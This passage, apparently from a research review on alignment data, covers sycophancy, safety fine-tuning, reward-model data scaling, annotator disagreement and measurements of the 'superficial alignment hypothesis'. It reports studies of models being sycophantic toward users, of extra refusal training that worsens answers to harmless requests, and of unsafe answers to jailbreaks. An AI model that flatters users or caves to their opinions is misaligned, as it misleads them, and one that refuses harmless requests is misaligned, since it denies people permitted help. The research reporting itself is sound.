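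The data seems to matter more than the training stage. In much of OLMo's preference data, the preferred responses came from a large model that was far more sycophantic than the small model that wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, the sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, it fell to 0.6%. Yet they found no examples in the data of a model openly caving in to a user.

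### Consistency across samples

An assistant usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. The safety results above provide little information about this variation. Zhou and colleagues drew one response per prompt, so LIMA's 80% does not show whether the model always fails on the same six prompts or sometimes fails on many. Wang and colleagues had their models choose the most probable word at every step, which removes the randomness users normally encounter.

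Inconsistent safety matters when a user can try again. If every response to a harmful request independently has a 95% chance of being safe, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer. Some inconsistency comes from a lack of knowledge. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, conflicting answers from a model were a useful sign that it did not know the answer, and fine-tuning on style would not supply the missing knowledge.

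### A pattern with exceptions

| Property | What a small dataset achieved | What stayed weak or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Format and tone | Three examples in the prompt, or about 100 in training, were enough | A warmer tone can reduce accuracy |
| Following instructions | Six examples fixed one formatting weakness | General scores kept rising with thousands more |
| Conversation | Thirty dialogues removed most failures | Judgement about the user's objections |
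| Refusing open harm | 500 to 1,000 safety examples greatly reduced harmful answers | Harmless requests with alarming words |
| Recognising hidden harm | 1,000 examples with reasoning made most responses safe | About 12% of responses to jailbreaks were unsafe |
| Admitting ignorance | 1,000 labels worked after a stage with 560,000 questions | The labels alone did no better than repeated sampling |
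| Resisting flattery | A few hundred targeted examples can help | General assistant training often makes it worse |
| Consistency | No direct measurement | How often a safe answer turns unsafe on a second try |

Small datasets mostly instill properties that are visible in the form of a single reply, and mostly leave weak those that require judgement about facts, intent or consequences. Instruction following is a partial exception because it keeps improving with more data, even though a reader can often check it in one reply.

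Judgement is not always hard to improve, as results on sycophancy show. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the small model SmolLM was sycophantic on 24% of 100 true-or-false questions before fine-tuning and on 1% afterwards. The training data presented similar questions both with and without a user's opinion, and the target was always the correct answer. The automated researchers also reduced sycophancy and deception, using training sets that typically had fewer than 500 examples.

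In both cases, the training targeted a known, measurable failure. The SmolLM test also used the same kind of question as the training, so it is weak evidence about how the model would respond to a user who wants praise for a bad business plan. A developer who wants a broadly aligned assistant has to find the failures first, then check that fixing one has not made another worse, as happened when extra refusal training worsened responses to harmless requests.

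## How much preference data reward models need, and the limit set by disagreement among annotators

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on a thousand examples and no preference data, while developers of commercial assistants have collected hundreds of thousands or millions of judgements about which of two responses is better. If a reward model needs that many judgements to learn what people prefer, a thousand examples may be a small part of the data needed to instill values. In experiments, though, extra judgements often improve a reward model very little, partly because annotators disagree.

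### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With $r(x, y)$ as the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%.

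The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can rank two answers without indicating whether either is acceptable. It also fits a single set of scores to all annotators. If 84 of 100 annotators prefer the first response, training pushes the difference towards 1.66, the natural logarithm of 84/16, whether the other 16 made a mistake or wanted something different.

### What successive datasets achieved

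To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, for a total of between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Many of these were nearly redundant, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they were all shuffled together, so the researchers trained it on all the comparisons for a prompt at once. The resulting models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The small difference suggests that the models learned mostly shared preferences.

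In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Each doubling of the data raised the reward models' accuracy by roughly the same amount. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. Models trained on a mixture learned to judge both. The models had also gone through an earlier stage of preference training, which the 162,000 comparisons don't include.

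These totals are not directly comparable with the size of LIMA's dataset. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so all of Anthropic's choices would fit in about 20 kilobytes. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens each, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of a response. A preference dataset can therefore need many more examples than a dataset like LIMA's without teaching a model more.

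Later researchers got better results from fewer comparisons. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA collected ratings for 10,681 pairs of responses. They trained Llama 3 70B on these and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The model was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. Some of the advantage may come from the format of the labels, because annotators rated each response on five scales, including correctness and verbosity, instead of only picking the better one. The dataset also took more work than its size suggests. About 1,000 people contributed ratings, at least three rated each response, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the ratings.

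The successor dataset has 40,476 pairs, but quantity again mattered less than content. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model trained on the whole dataset scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, a harder test. One trained on only the 4,918 pairs about science and mathematics scored 78.4%, and one trained on only the 8,063 multilingual pairs scored 82.4%. One trained on only the 8,857 coding pairs scored 73.5%. The coding annotators were told to consider comments and coding style, while the test's coding questions depend only on whether the code works.

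The model trained on science and mathematics pairs also scored 94.3% on the safety part of the test, although the researchers had filtered unsafe prompts and responses out of the dataset. A few thousand of these pairs are unlikely to have taught it to judge harm. The researchers started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, so the ability probably came from that training or from pretraining.

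In the largest of these projects, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. In tests with an early version of the collection, 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, but adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 pairs from the checked set were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

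Reward models that write out their reasons can need even less data. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each comparison and another uses it to judge. Training the rubric writer on 12,000 samples instead of 1,000 raised the average score only from 85.6 to 86.0. The judge, however, improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 samples.

### Objective and subjective criteria

How soon extra data stops helping depends on whether the judgements have a correct answer. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one, and tracked their errors on three kinds of test.

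With more training data, all the models kept getting better at detecting flawed answers written to look good. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model improved on every test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest did not generalize to any. On tests of subjective preference, errors quickly levelled off or rose for models of every size. These tests used judgements by trained annotators, by GPT-4 and by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers.

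Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests partly reward style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length, and picked the better answer about 82% of the time when it was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy rose in cases where the better answer was shorter, and the models relied less on style. This should make them better judges, but it lowers their scores wherever the people or the model supplying the labels favour long, heavily formatted answers.

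A further test, in which the researchers used their largest reward model to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, supports this explanation. On AlpacaEval, the quality of the chosen answers peaked after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to favor concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million. But style doesn't explain everything. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still gave no improvement.

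They also fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three existing preference datasets, without the Stack Exchange training. The table shows the resulting accuracy, adjusted for style.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Mathematics | 69.9% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| General knowledge | 70.2% | 72.4% | 79.0% |
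| Coding | 70.5% | 75.0% | 82.3% |

Accuracy rose by three points on users' choices and by twelve on coding. The datasets came from different sources, so they differ in more than size, but the same three datasets produced both gains.

### The highest possible accuracy

How often annotators agree with each other limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. This limit doesn't apply to a test where one answer is right and the other wrong, on which a model can in principle reach 100%.

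For each pair of responses, let $m$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular one, so that $m$ lies between 1/2 and 1. A model that does not know which annotator will judge the pair can do no better than to predict the popular choice, and it will be right with probability $m$. Two annotators picked at random both choose the popular response with probability $m^2$ and both choose the other with probability $(1-m)^2$. Writing $m = 1/2 + d$, where $d$ measures how one-sided the pair is, the probability that they agree is

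$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + d\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - d\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2d^2.$$

Averaging over all the pairs in a test gives the overall agreement rate $a$ and the best possible accuracy $A$:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\overline{d^2}, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \overline{d}.$$

The agreement rate fixes the average of $d^2$ but not the average of $d$, so it determines only a range for $A$. Since $d$ is never more than 1/2, $d^2$ is never more than $d/2$, and $\overline{d}$ must be at least $2\,\overline{d^2} = a - 1/2$. The square of an average also never exceeds the average of the squares, so $\overline{d}$ is at most $\sqrt{\overline{d^2}}$. Together these give

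$$a \;\le\; A \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{a - 1/2}{2}}.$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, a reward model's best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, because a perfect model then predicts every label in the first group and half of those in the second (46% + 27%). It is 84% if annotators split 84% to 16% on every pair. Predicting the majority choice is then right 84% of the time, and two annotators still agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or about 73%.

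Finding where a dataset falls in this range requires several judgements of each pair, which developers often merge into one label before publishing. If the test label is the majority vote of three annotators, the top of the range rises from 84% to about 93%, because the vote overrules many minority choices. The bottom stays at 73%, because the vote is still random on pairs that divide annotators evenly.

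### Published agreement rates

The contractors who supplied OpenAI's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which limits a reward model's accuracy in predicting their choices to somewhere between about 73% and 84%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4%, so they may have been at the limit or as much as 11 points below it. A second group of contractors, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, which puts the limit for their choices between 77% and 87%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites similar published agreement rates of 76% for judging summaries and 73% for general instructions.

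The rates for the LIMA comparisons look higher, but Zhou and colleagues counted ties differently. They gave one point when two annotators made the same choice, half a point when only one declared a tie, and none otherwise. Agreement was 82% among crowd workers and 78% among the authors. If these were ordinary agreement rates, the best possible accuracy would be 82–90% for the crowd workers' labels and 78–87% for the authors'. The true limits are probably lower, because two annotators who both declare a tie earn a full point but might well choose differently if they had to choose. The scores come from only 50 examples, so the margin of error is around ten points.

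Anthropic's figure is lower, with its researchers and crowdworkers agreeing about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons. The formula does not apply here because it assumes that both annotators come from the same group. The largest reward model, trained only on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual errors.

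The HelpSteer datasets show much higher agreement, partly because their makers removed disagreements. Their papers report weighted kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.791 as Wang and colleagues clarified the instructions, removed unreliable annotators, kept only the three closest ratings for each response and dropped responses on which annotators still disagreed. HelpSteer3-Preference used similar filters and reached 0.89. These figures describe the filtered data, so they overestimate how often two annotators would agree about an ordinary request.

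### What a plateau means

A reward model may stop improving after a few thousand comparisons because it has learned what people value, because the training labels contain nothing more for it to learn, or because the test labels are too noisy to show further improvement.

A reward model can still learn the right preferences from labels with random errors, but it needs more data. If annotators accidentally pick the wrong response a quarter of the time, the better response still gets more votes, but its lead is half as large, and detecting a lead half the size takes about four times as many comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that randomly swapping some preferred and rejected responses did not at first reduce reward models' performance, although it did affect their confidence. Random errors in a test set also limit the score a model can get. If about a fifth of the test labels are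 wrong, a reward model that ranks almost every pair correctly will still score only about 80%.

The Skywork experiments show that a plateau can come from bad labels in the training data. After the 12 million unchecked pairs had not helped, Liu and colleagues took pairs that had failed their checks and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Training on the swapped pairs improved the reward model, so many of the original labels must have been the wrong way round, at least by the standard of the checks and tests.

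Better labels also raised scores on subjective preferences. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on the 26 million checked pairs, predicted 77.3% of Chatbot Arena users' choices, compared with about 64% for the best earlier open reward models. The 68% in the *WorldPM* results was therefore probably not the limit set by disagreement, though the two teams scored the test somewhat differently. More human effort per label also helped. Annotators' work raised the Skywork model's average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, a search engine and other tools.

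Some disagreement will remain even with careful annotators, because people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the most contested pairs, which the dataset's makers later removed. Both figures leave out pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

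The researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in a sample of these pairs, and found that some had several. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one example, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Whether the assistant should comply or refuse was a cause in only about 5%.

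Annotators thus disagree mostly about style or what the user meant, and only occasionally about right and wrong. A reward model could get close to the limit on accuracy by learning how long most people like answers to be, without learning much about honesty or harm. But because few of the disagreements are about values, accuracy that levels off well below 100% is poor evidence that values are hard to learn.

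Standard reward models also fail to capture disagreement among annotators. Those Zhang and colleagues tested predicted between 64% and 68% of individual annotators' choices, and favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The researchers also trained models to predict a range of scores for each response. These were better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed, but the best of them was barely more accurate at predicting choices (66% and 68% on the two datasets). We would expect this if much of the remaining error comes from differences between annotators.

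### How much data it takes to overcome a base model's leanings

A reward model starts as a language model, and its pretraining affects which answers it scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

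Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals and ability, from communion, which concerns relationships with others. Across 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words relatively higher. The pattern reversed across 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The probabilities that the original pretrained models gave to these words showed the same leanings.

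The researchers trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical data and settings, to measure how much data it takes to close the gap between the two. They used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from one dataset and 77,000 from another. More data narrowed the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. On the second dataset, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. A model based on Qwen, which favours communion even more than Gemma does, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. In a pair of reward models from another team, the gap was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

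This is ten times as much data as HelpSteer2 needed to produce one of the best reward models of its time. The smaller amount was enough for a model to recognise good answers on a benchmark, while the larger amount was needed to override a preference that the comparisons were not designed to change. A small dataset may therefore be enough to instill values that the base model already favours. For other values, the first few thousand comparisons could produce an excellent test score but leave the original leaning mostly in place. Bhatia and colleagues found something similar in assistants, whose stances on political and social questions seldom changed during preference training.

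However, these experiments used general preference data, and examples aimed at a particular leaning might change it much faster. In a side experiment, Christian and colleagues gave Gemma an "authoritarian" slant by fine-tuning it to favour ten words associated with authority. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a model will behave. A reward model that prefers "Freedom" to "Love" may still choose the same response as one with the opposite preference when a user asks for help with a difficult colleague. The researchers found that the difference between the Llama and Gemma assistants generally grew with model size, so increasing size alone is unlikely to remove it.

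## What "superficial" means and how it has been measured

Alignment may fairly be called "superficial" if small datasets mostly bring out what a base model already favours. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting changed tokens, tracking benchmark scores, adjusting a single layer and counting bits of information. They reach different conclusions, largely because they mean different things by "superficial".

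### The wording of the hypothesis

LIMA (Zhou et al.) states that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

LIMA does not define its main terms. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts could count as having the capability or as lacking it. A "subdistribution of formats" might mean only layout and tone, or it might include working through a problem step by step, or declining to help drug a neighbour's dog. It is also unclear where values fit. The hypothesis implies that a few examples are enough to teach honesty only if honesty is a format; otherwise it implies nothing about how many examples it takes.

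Critics have had to interpret the hypothesis themselves. Raghavendra and colleagues split it into three claims: a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, later training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task. This is stronger than the original, which qualifies the first claim with "almost entirely" and does not mention saturation.

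### Counting changed tokens

Lin and colleagues compared an aligned model with its base model one token at a time. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with both supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models, whose assistant versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, gave similar results.

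The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that organise or soften an answer, such as "However", "Here" and "Remember", and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual content seldom changed. In one answer about dogs, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all the base model's first choices. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches the language style of an assistant.

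The method overstates how alike the two models are, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has written. Without that text, it might have produced a list of further questions instead of an answer. Even if the base model would have been unlikely to choose only 8% of the tokens, that is about 20 tokens in a 250-token answer, and any of them could have sent the rest of the answer in another direction. The researchers also chose to count safety words as style, but when a user asks for help with a burglary, starting with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" changes one token and leads the model to help rather than refuse.

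Experiments on mathematics show how much a few tokens can matter. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version, SimpleRL, gave almost the same probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions, but it solved about 25% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult competition for school students, while the base model solved 8%.

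The researchers then let the base model write solutions, but used SimpleRL's next token wherever the two models' probabilities clearly differed. Changing about 38 tokens per solution, fewer than 4%, was enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of SimpleRL's solutions brought accuracy back down to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

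Another version, DAPO, solved about 45% of the problems. At the positions where it clearly differed from the base model, its most likely token was still in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. By Lin and colleagues' measure, then, training that raised a score more than fivefold would look superficial. Meng and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so the share of changed tokens depends partly on the training method.

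### Replacing training with a prompt

If alignment mostly changes a few opening and linking words, a prompt that encourages those words should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing three examples. In one example, a user wants to torture a friend who stole some money, and the reply offers sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond.

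OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, against 4.44 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored lower than its chat version, mainly on safety (4.29 against 5.00). Adding five more samples raised its safety score to 4.97 but lowered all its other scores. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and acting as an agent may still require training.

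Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on a wider range of base models. On the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, each of the nine base models had a lower average score with the prompt than its developer's own assistant, and the gap was widest for some of the most capable models.

| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's assistant |
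|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Much of the gap came from the second turn, where the GPT-4 base model scored 5.04 and the assistant 9.03. URIAL's samples are all single exchanges, so they don't show how to handle a follow-up. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the Llama assistant's 7.73.

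Some of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues generated text. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples in the prompt, and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model could evidently give decent answers already, but its score depended heavily on the settings. The fine-tuned version did about equally well under all of them, so training had made good answers dependable even when the model picked its tokens partly at random.

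Zhao and colleagues also tested what a model picks up from the samples. When they deleted the questions and kept only the answers, Mistral's score barely changed (6.94). When they paired each question with an answer to a different kind of question, the score fell to 4.13. The samples seem to work largely by showing what a good answer looks like, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but a sample in the wrong style is worse than no sample.

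### How scores grow with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a few examples saturate performance by fine-tuning base models on growing datasets for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. In every case, the score $P$ fitted a power law in the number of examples $D$,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. For Llama 3 8B, that factor is about 1.35 for mathematics, between 1.1 and 1.2 for instruction following (depending on the dataset) and 1.1 for coding. Its fitted accuracy in mathematics rises from about 36% with 100 examples to 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500.

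The curve must flatten eventually, because a power law has no plateau and this one would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples. Within the range they tested, though, the researchers saw no sign that improvement stopped at a thousand examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also questioned the claim that knowledge comes only from pretraining. They collected 100 news events that Llama 3 8B could not have learned about in pretraining and fine-tuned it on questions about them. It answered 65% of direct questions correctly, but only 37% of questions that required combining an event with another fact. A copy first trained to reason in several steps, on data without recent news, reached 81% and 55%. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

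Their results count against the strong version they tested, but less against Zhou and colleagues' wording, since a hundred news events add very little to what a model learns in pretraining. A rising curve also doesn't show whether the extra examples taught a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. A base model that can sometimes solve a problem may need thousands of examples before it solves such problems consistently.

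### What the output layer can change

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define the superficial part of alignment by where in the network it can take place. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, which produce a list of numbers $f(x)$ summarising the text so far. A final matrix $W$ turns this summary into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze the base model's layers and trained only an addition to its final matrix, so that the scores became

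$$(W + \Delta W)\,f(x).$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's. Whatever this adjustment can reproduce counts as superficial, because it leaves the model's earlier processing of the text unchanged. The aligned models were Meta's Llama 2 Chat assistants.

| Model and test | Base model | With adjusted output layer | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
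| 7B, harmful responses | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, harmful responses | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 13B, school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The adjustment reproduced the whole improvement in safety but only 53–62% of the improvement in mathematics. In one problem, the adjusted model set out its working like the chat model but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model wrote the correct total, $694, with a 6 where its base model ranked an 8 higher. A count of changed tokens would give that digit the same weight as a stylistic word such as "However".

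The safety result suggests that the base model's internal summary already distinguished harmful requests from others, and that the final step only had to use that distinction. However, the harmful requests in the test were obvious, and the researchers trained the adjustment partly on questions from the same datasets used in the test. The result therefore does not extend to requests that hide their purpose.

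A change that is superficial in this sense may still require many parameters and a lot of data. The adjusted matrix in the 7B model has about 131 million entries, and Chen and colleagues fitted it to the outputs of an assistant that Meta had trained on about 3 million preference pairs. When they instead fine-tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's thousand examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 66% to 84%.

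A training stage can also change the network well below its output layer without changing what the model knows. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether negated statements, such as that a city is not in a certain country, were true. Simple classifiers could recover the correct answer from the internal states of the base model OLMo 2 7B without error, but the model's own answers hardly reflected it. Supervised fine-tuning largely fixed the answers, which fits the idea of elicitation because the information was already there. But when Laubrock combined layers from the base model with layers from the fine-tuned one, most of the improvement depended on layers 9 to 16, in the middle of the network.

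### Superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues try to settle what the hypothesis claims in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They replace its vague terms with a length in bits. A task $T$ in their sense has a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S(x, y)$ that scores output $y$ for input $x$. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs,

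$$\mathrm{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))].$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

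The difference between $C(T_\delta)$ and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the amount of information the model contains about the task. On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The researchers built such programs in three ways:

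- **Training data.** The program contains some compressed examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself does the compression. A token to which it gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token with even odds costs 1 bit and a token with odds of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10.
- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The program lists these weights, usually at 16 bits each.
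- **Prompts.** The program contains a prompt, compressed in the same way as the training examples, and places it before every question.

The length of a program includes its Python script but not standard software libraries. Measuring length this way puts a thousand training examples, an adapter and a prompt like URIAL on the same scale. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, the medium ones mostly contained training data, and the longest ones used adapters or whole retrained models.

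Before any adaptation, three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. If that program was a prompt, its script took up 3,704 bits, leaving about 650 for the prompt itself. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, from 22.6 to 34.4.

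Reaching a pretrained model's best score took a far longer program. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for its best result in mathematics and 25 million (3 megabytes) for instruction following. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) in mathematics. That last figure is probably a large overestimate, since it is about the size of the model, which suggests that the program stores a full retrained copy. The training data was only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

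After post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining), these lengths fell sharply. Making a program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score, and the best scores were higher than before. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics. Both models' post-training included training data for these two tasks, which could explain part of the drop in length. Either way, the information was still needed. Post-training, which used 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, moved it into the weights, which the definition does not count.

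Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their definition to answer two earlier critiques. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a short program can be enough to reach one target score even if a higher score requires a long one, so scores that keep rising do not refute the hypothesis. For instance, a 151-kilobyte program brings Olmo3-32B to 78.4% in mathematics, but even their longest programs did not do much better. They reply to Chen and colleagues that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to what an output layer can do. Training only that layer gave neither short programs nor high scores.

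The replies are sound, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. The researchers found no principled way to set a cut-off for program length or score, so they report the whole curve instead. They also cannot estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity of a task without a model, and have to assume it is large.

### What a measurement for values would need

A computer can score every task in that study by checking answers to school problems, the wording of translations, or compliance with rules such as writing only in lowercase. The 4,358-bit figure is a result about mathematics, so it doesn't support the idea that values are especially easy to instill. If anything, it weakens the small-data argument's premise that abilities are harder to instill than values, because it shows how little information it can take to bring out an ability.

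To produce a comparable figure for honesty, researchers would first have to specify inputs that test for a value and not only a stance, such as long tasks in which the model has to admit that an assigned program does not work. The scoring function would have to measure the model's behavior, not the values it professes.

The test would also have to rule out trivial programs. A short script that declines every request gets a perfect safety score if all the requests are harmful. Adding harmless requests rules out that script, but a slightly longer one could still score well by declining only requests that contain alarming words. To show that a program has brought out a disposition, researchers would need test situations that differ from any examples in the program.

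Laubrock's training study shows what suitable controls might look like. OLMo 2 7B learned from 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Copies trained on the same kind of examples with random labels, or on an unrelated judgement in the same layout, stayed close to chance, so practice with the format could not explain the improvement. The correctly trained model did almost perfectly on new news texts and well on summaries of textbooks, but worse than chance on short chat messages, where the cues it had learned indicated the wrong answer. A test of honesty limited to one kind of conversation could miss the same problem.

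Average scores can hide rare but serious failures here, as they can in LIMA's comparisons. Researchers could give more weight to the highest-stakes situations, or require a minimum score in each group of situations. To compare a value with an ability, they would also need whole curves for both, because solving 72% of mathematics problems is not equivalent to handling 72% of situations honestly.

Even then, a short program would not prove that a value is easy to instill in every sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, and they could use 395,000 mathematics examples for that work. In these terms, Hilton's suggestion that "be intent aligned" contains very little information is a prediction that $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ will be small for a capable enough model. The instruction is short, but its length is an upper limit on the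 complexity of the task only if the model follows it well enough to reach the target score.

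## What pretraining and teacher models have already paid for

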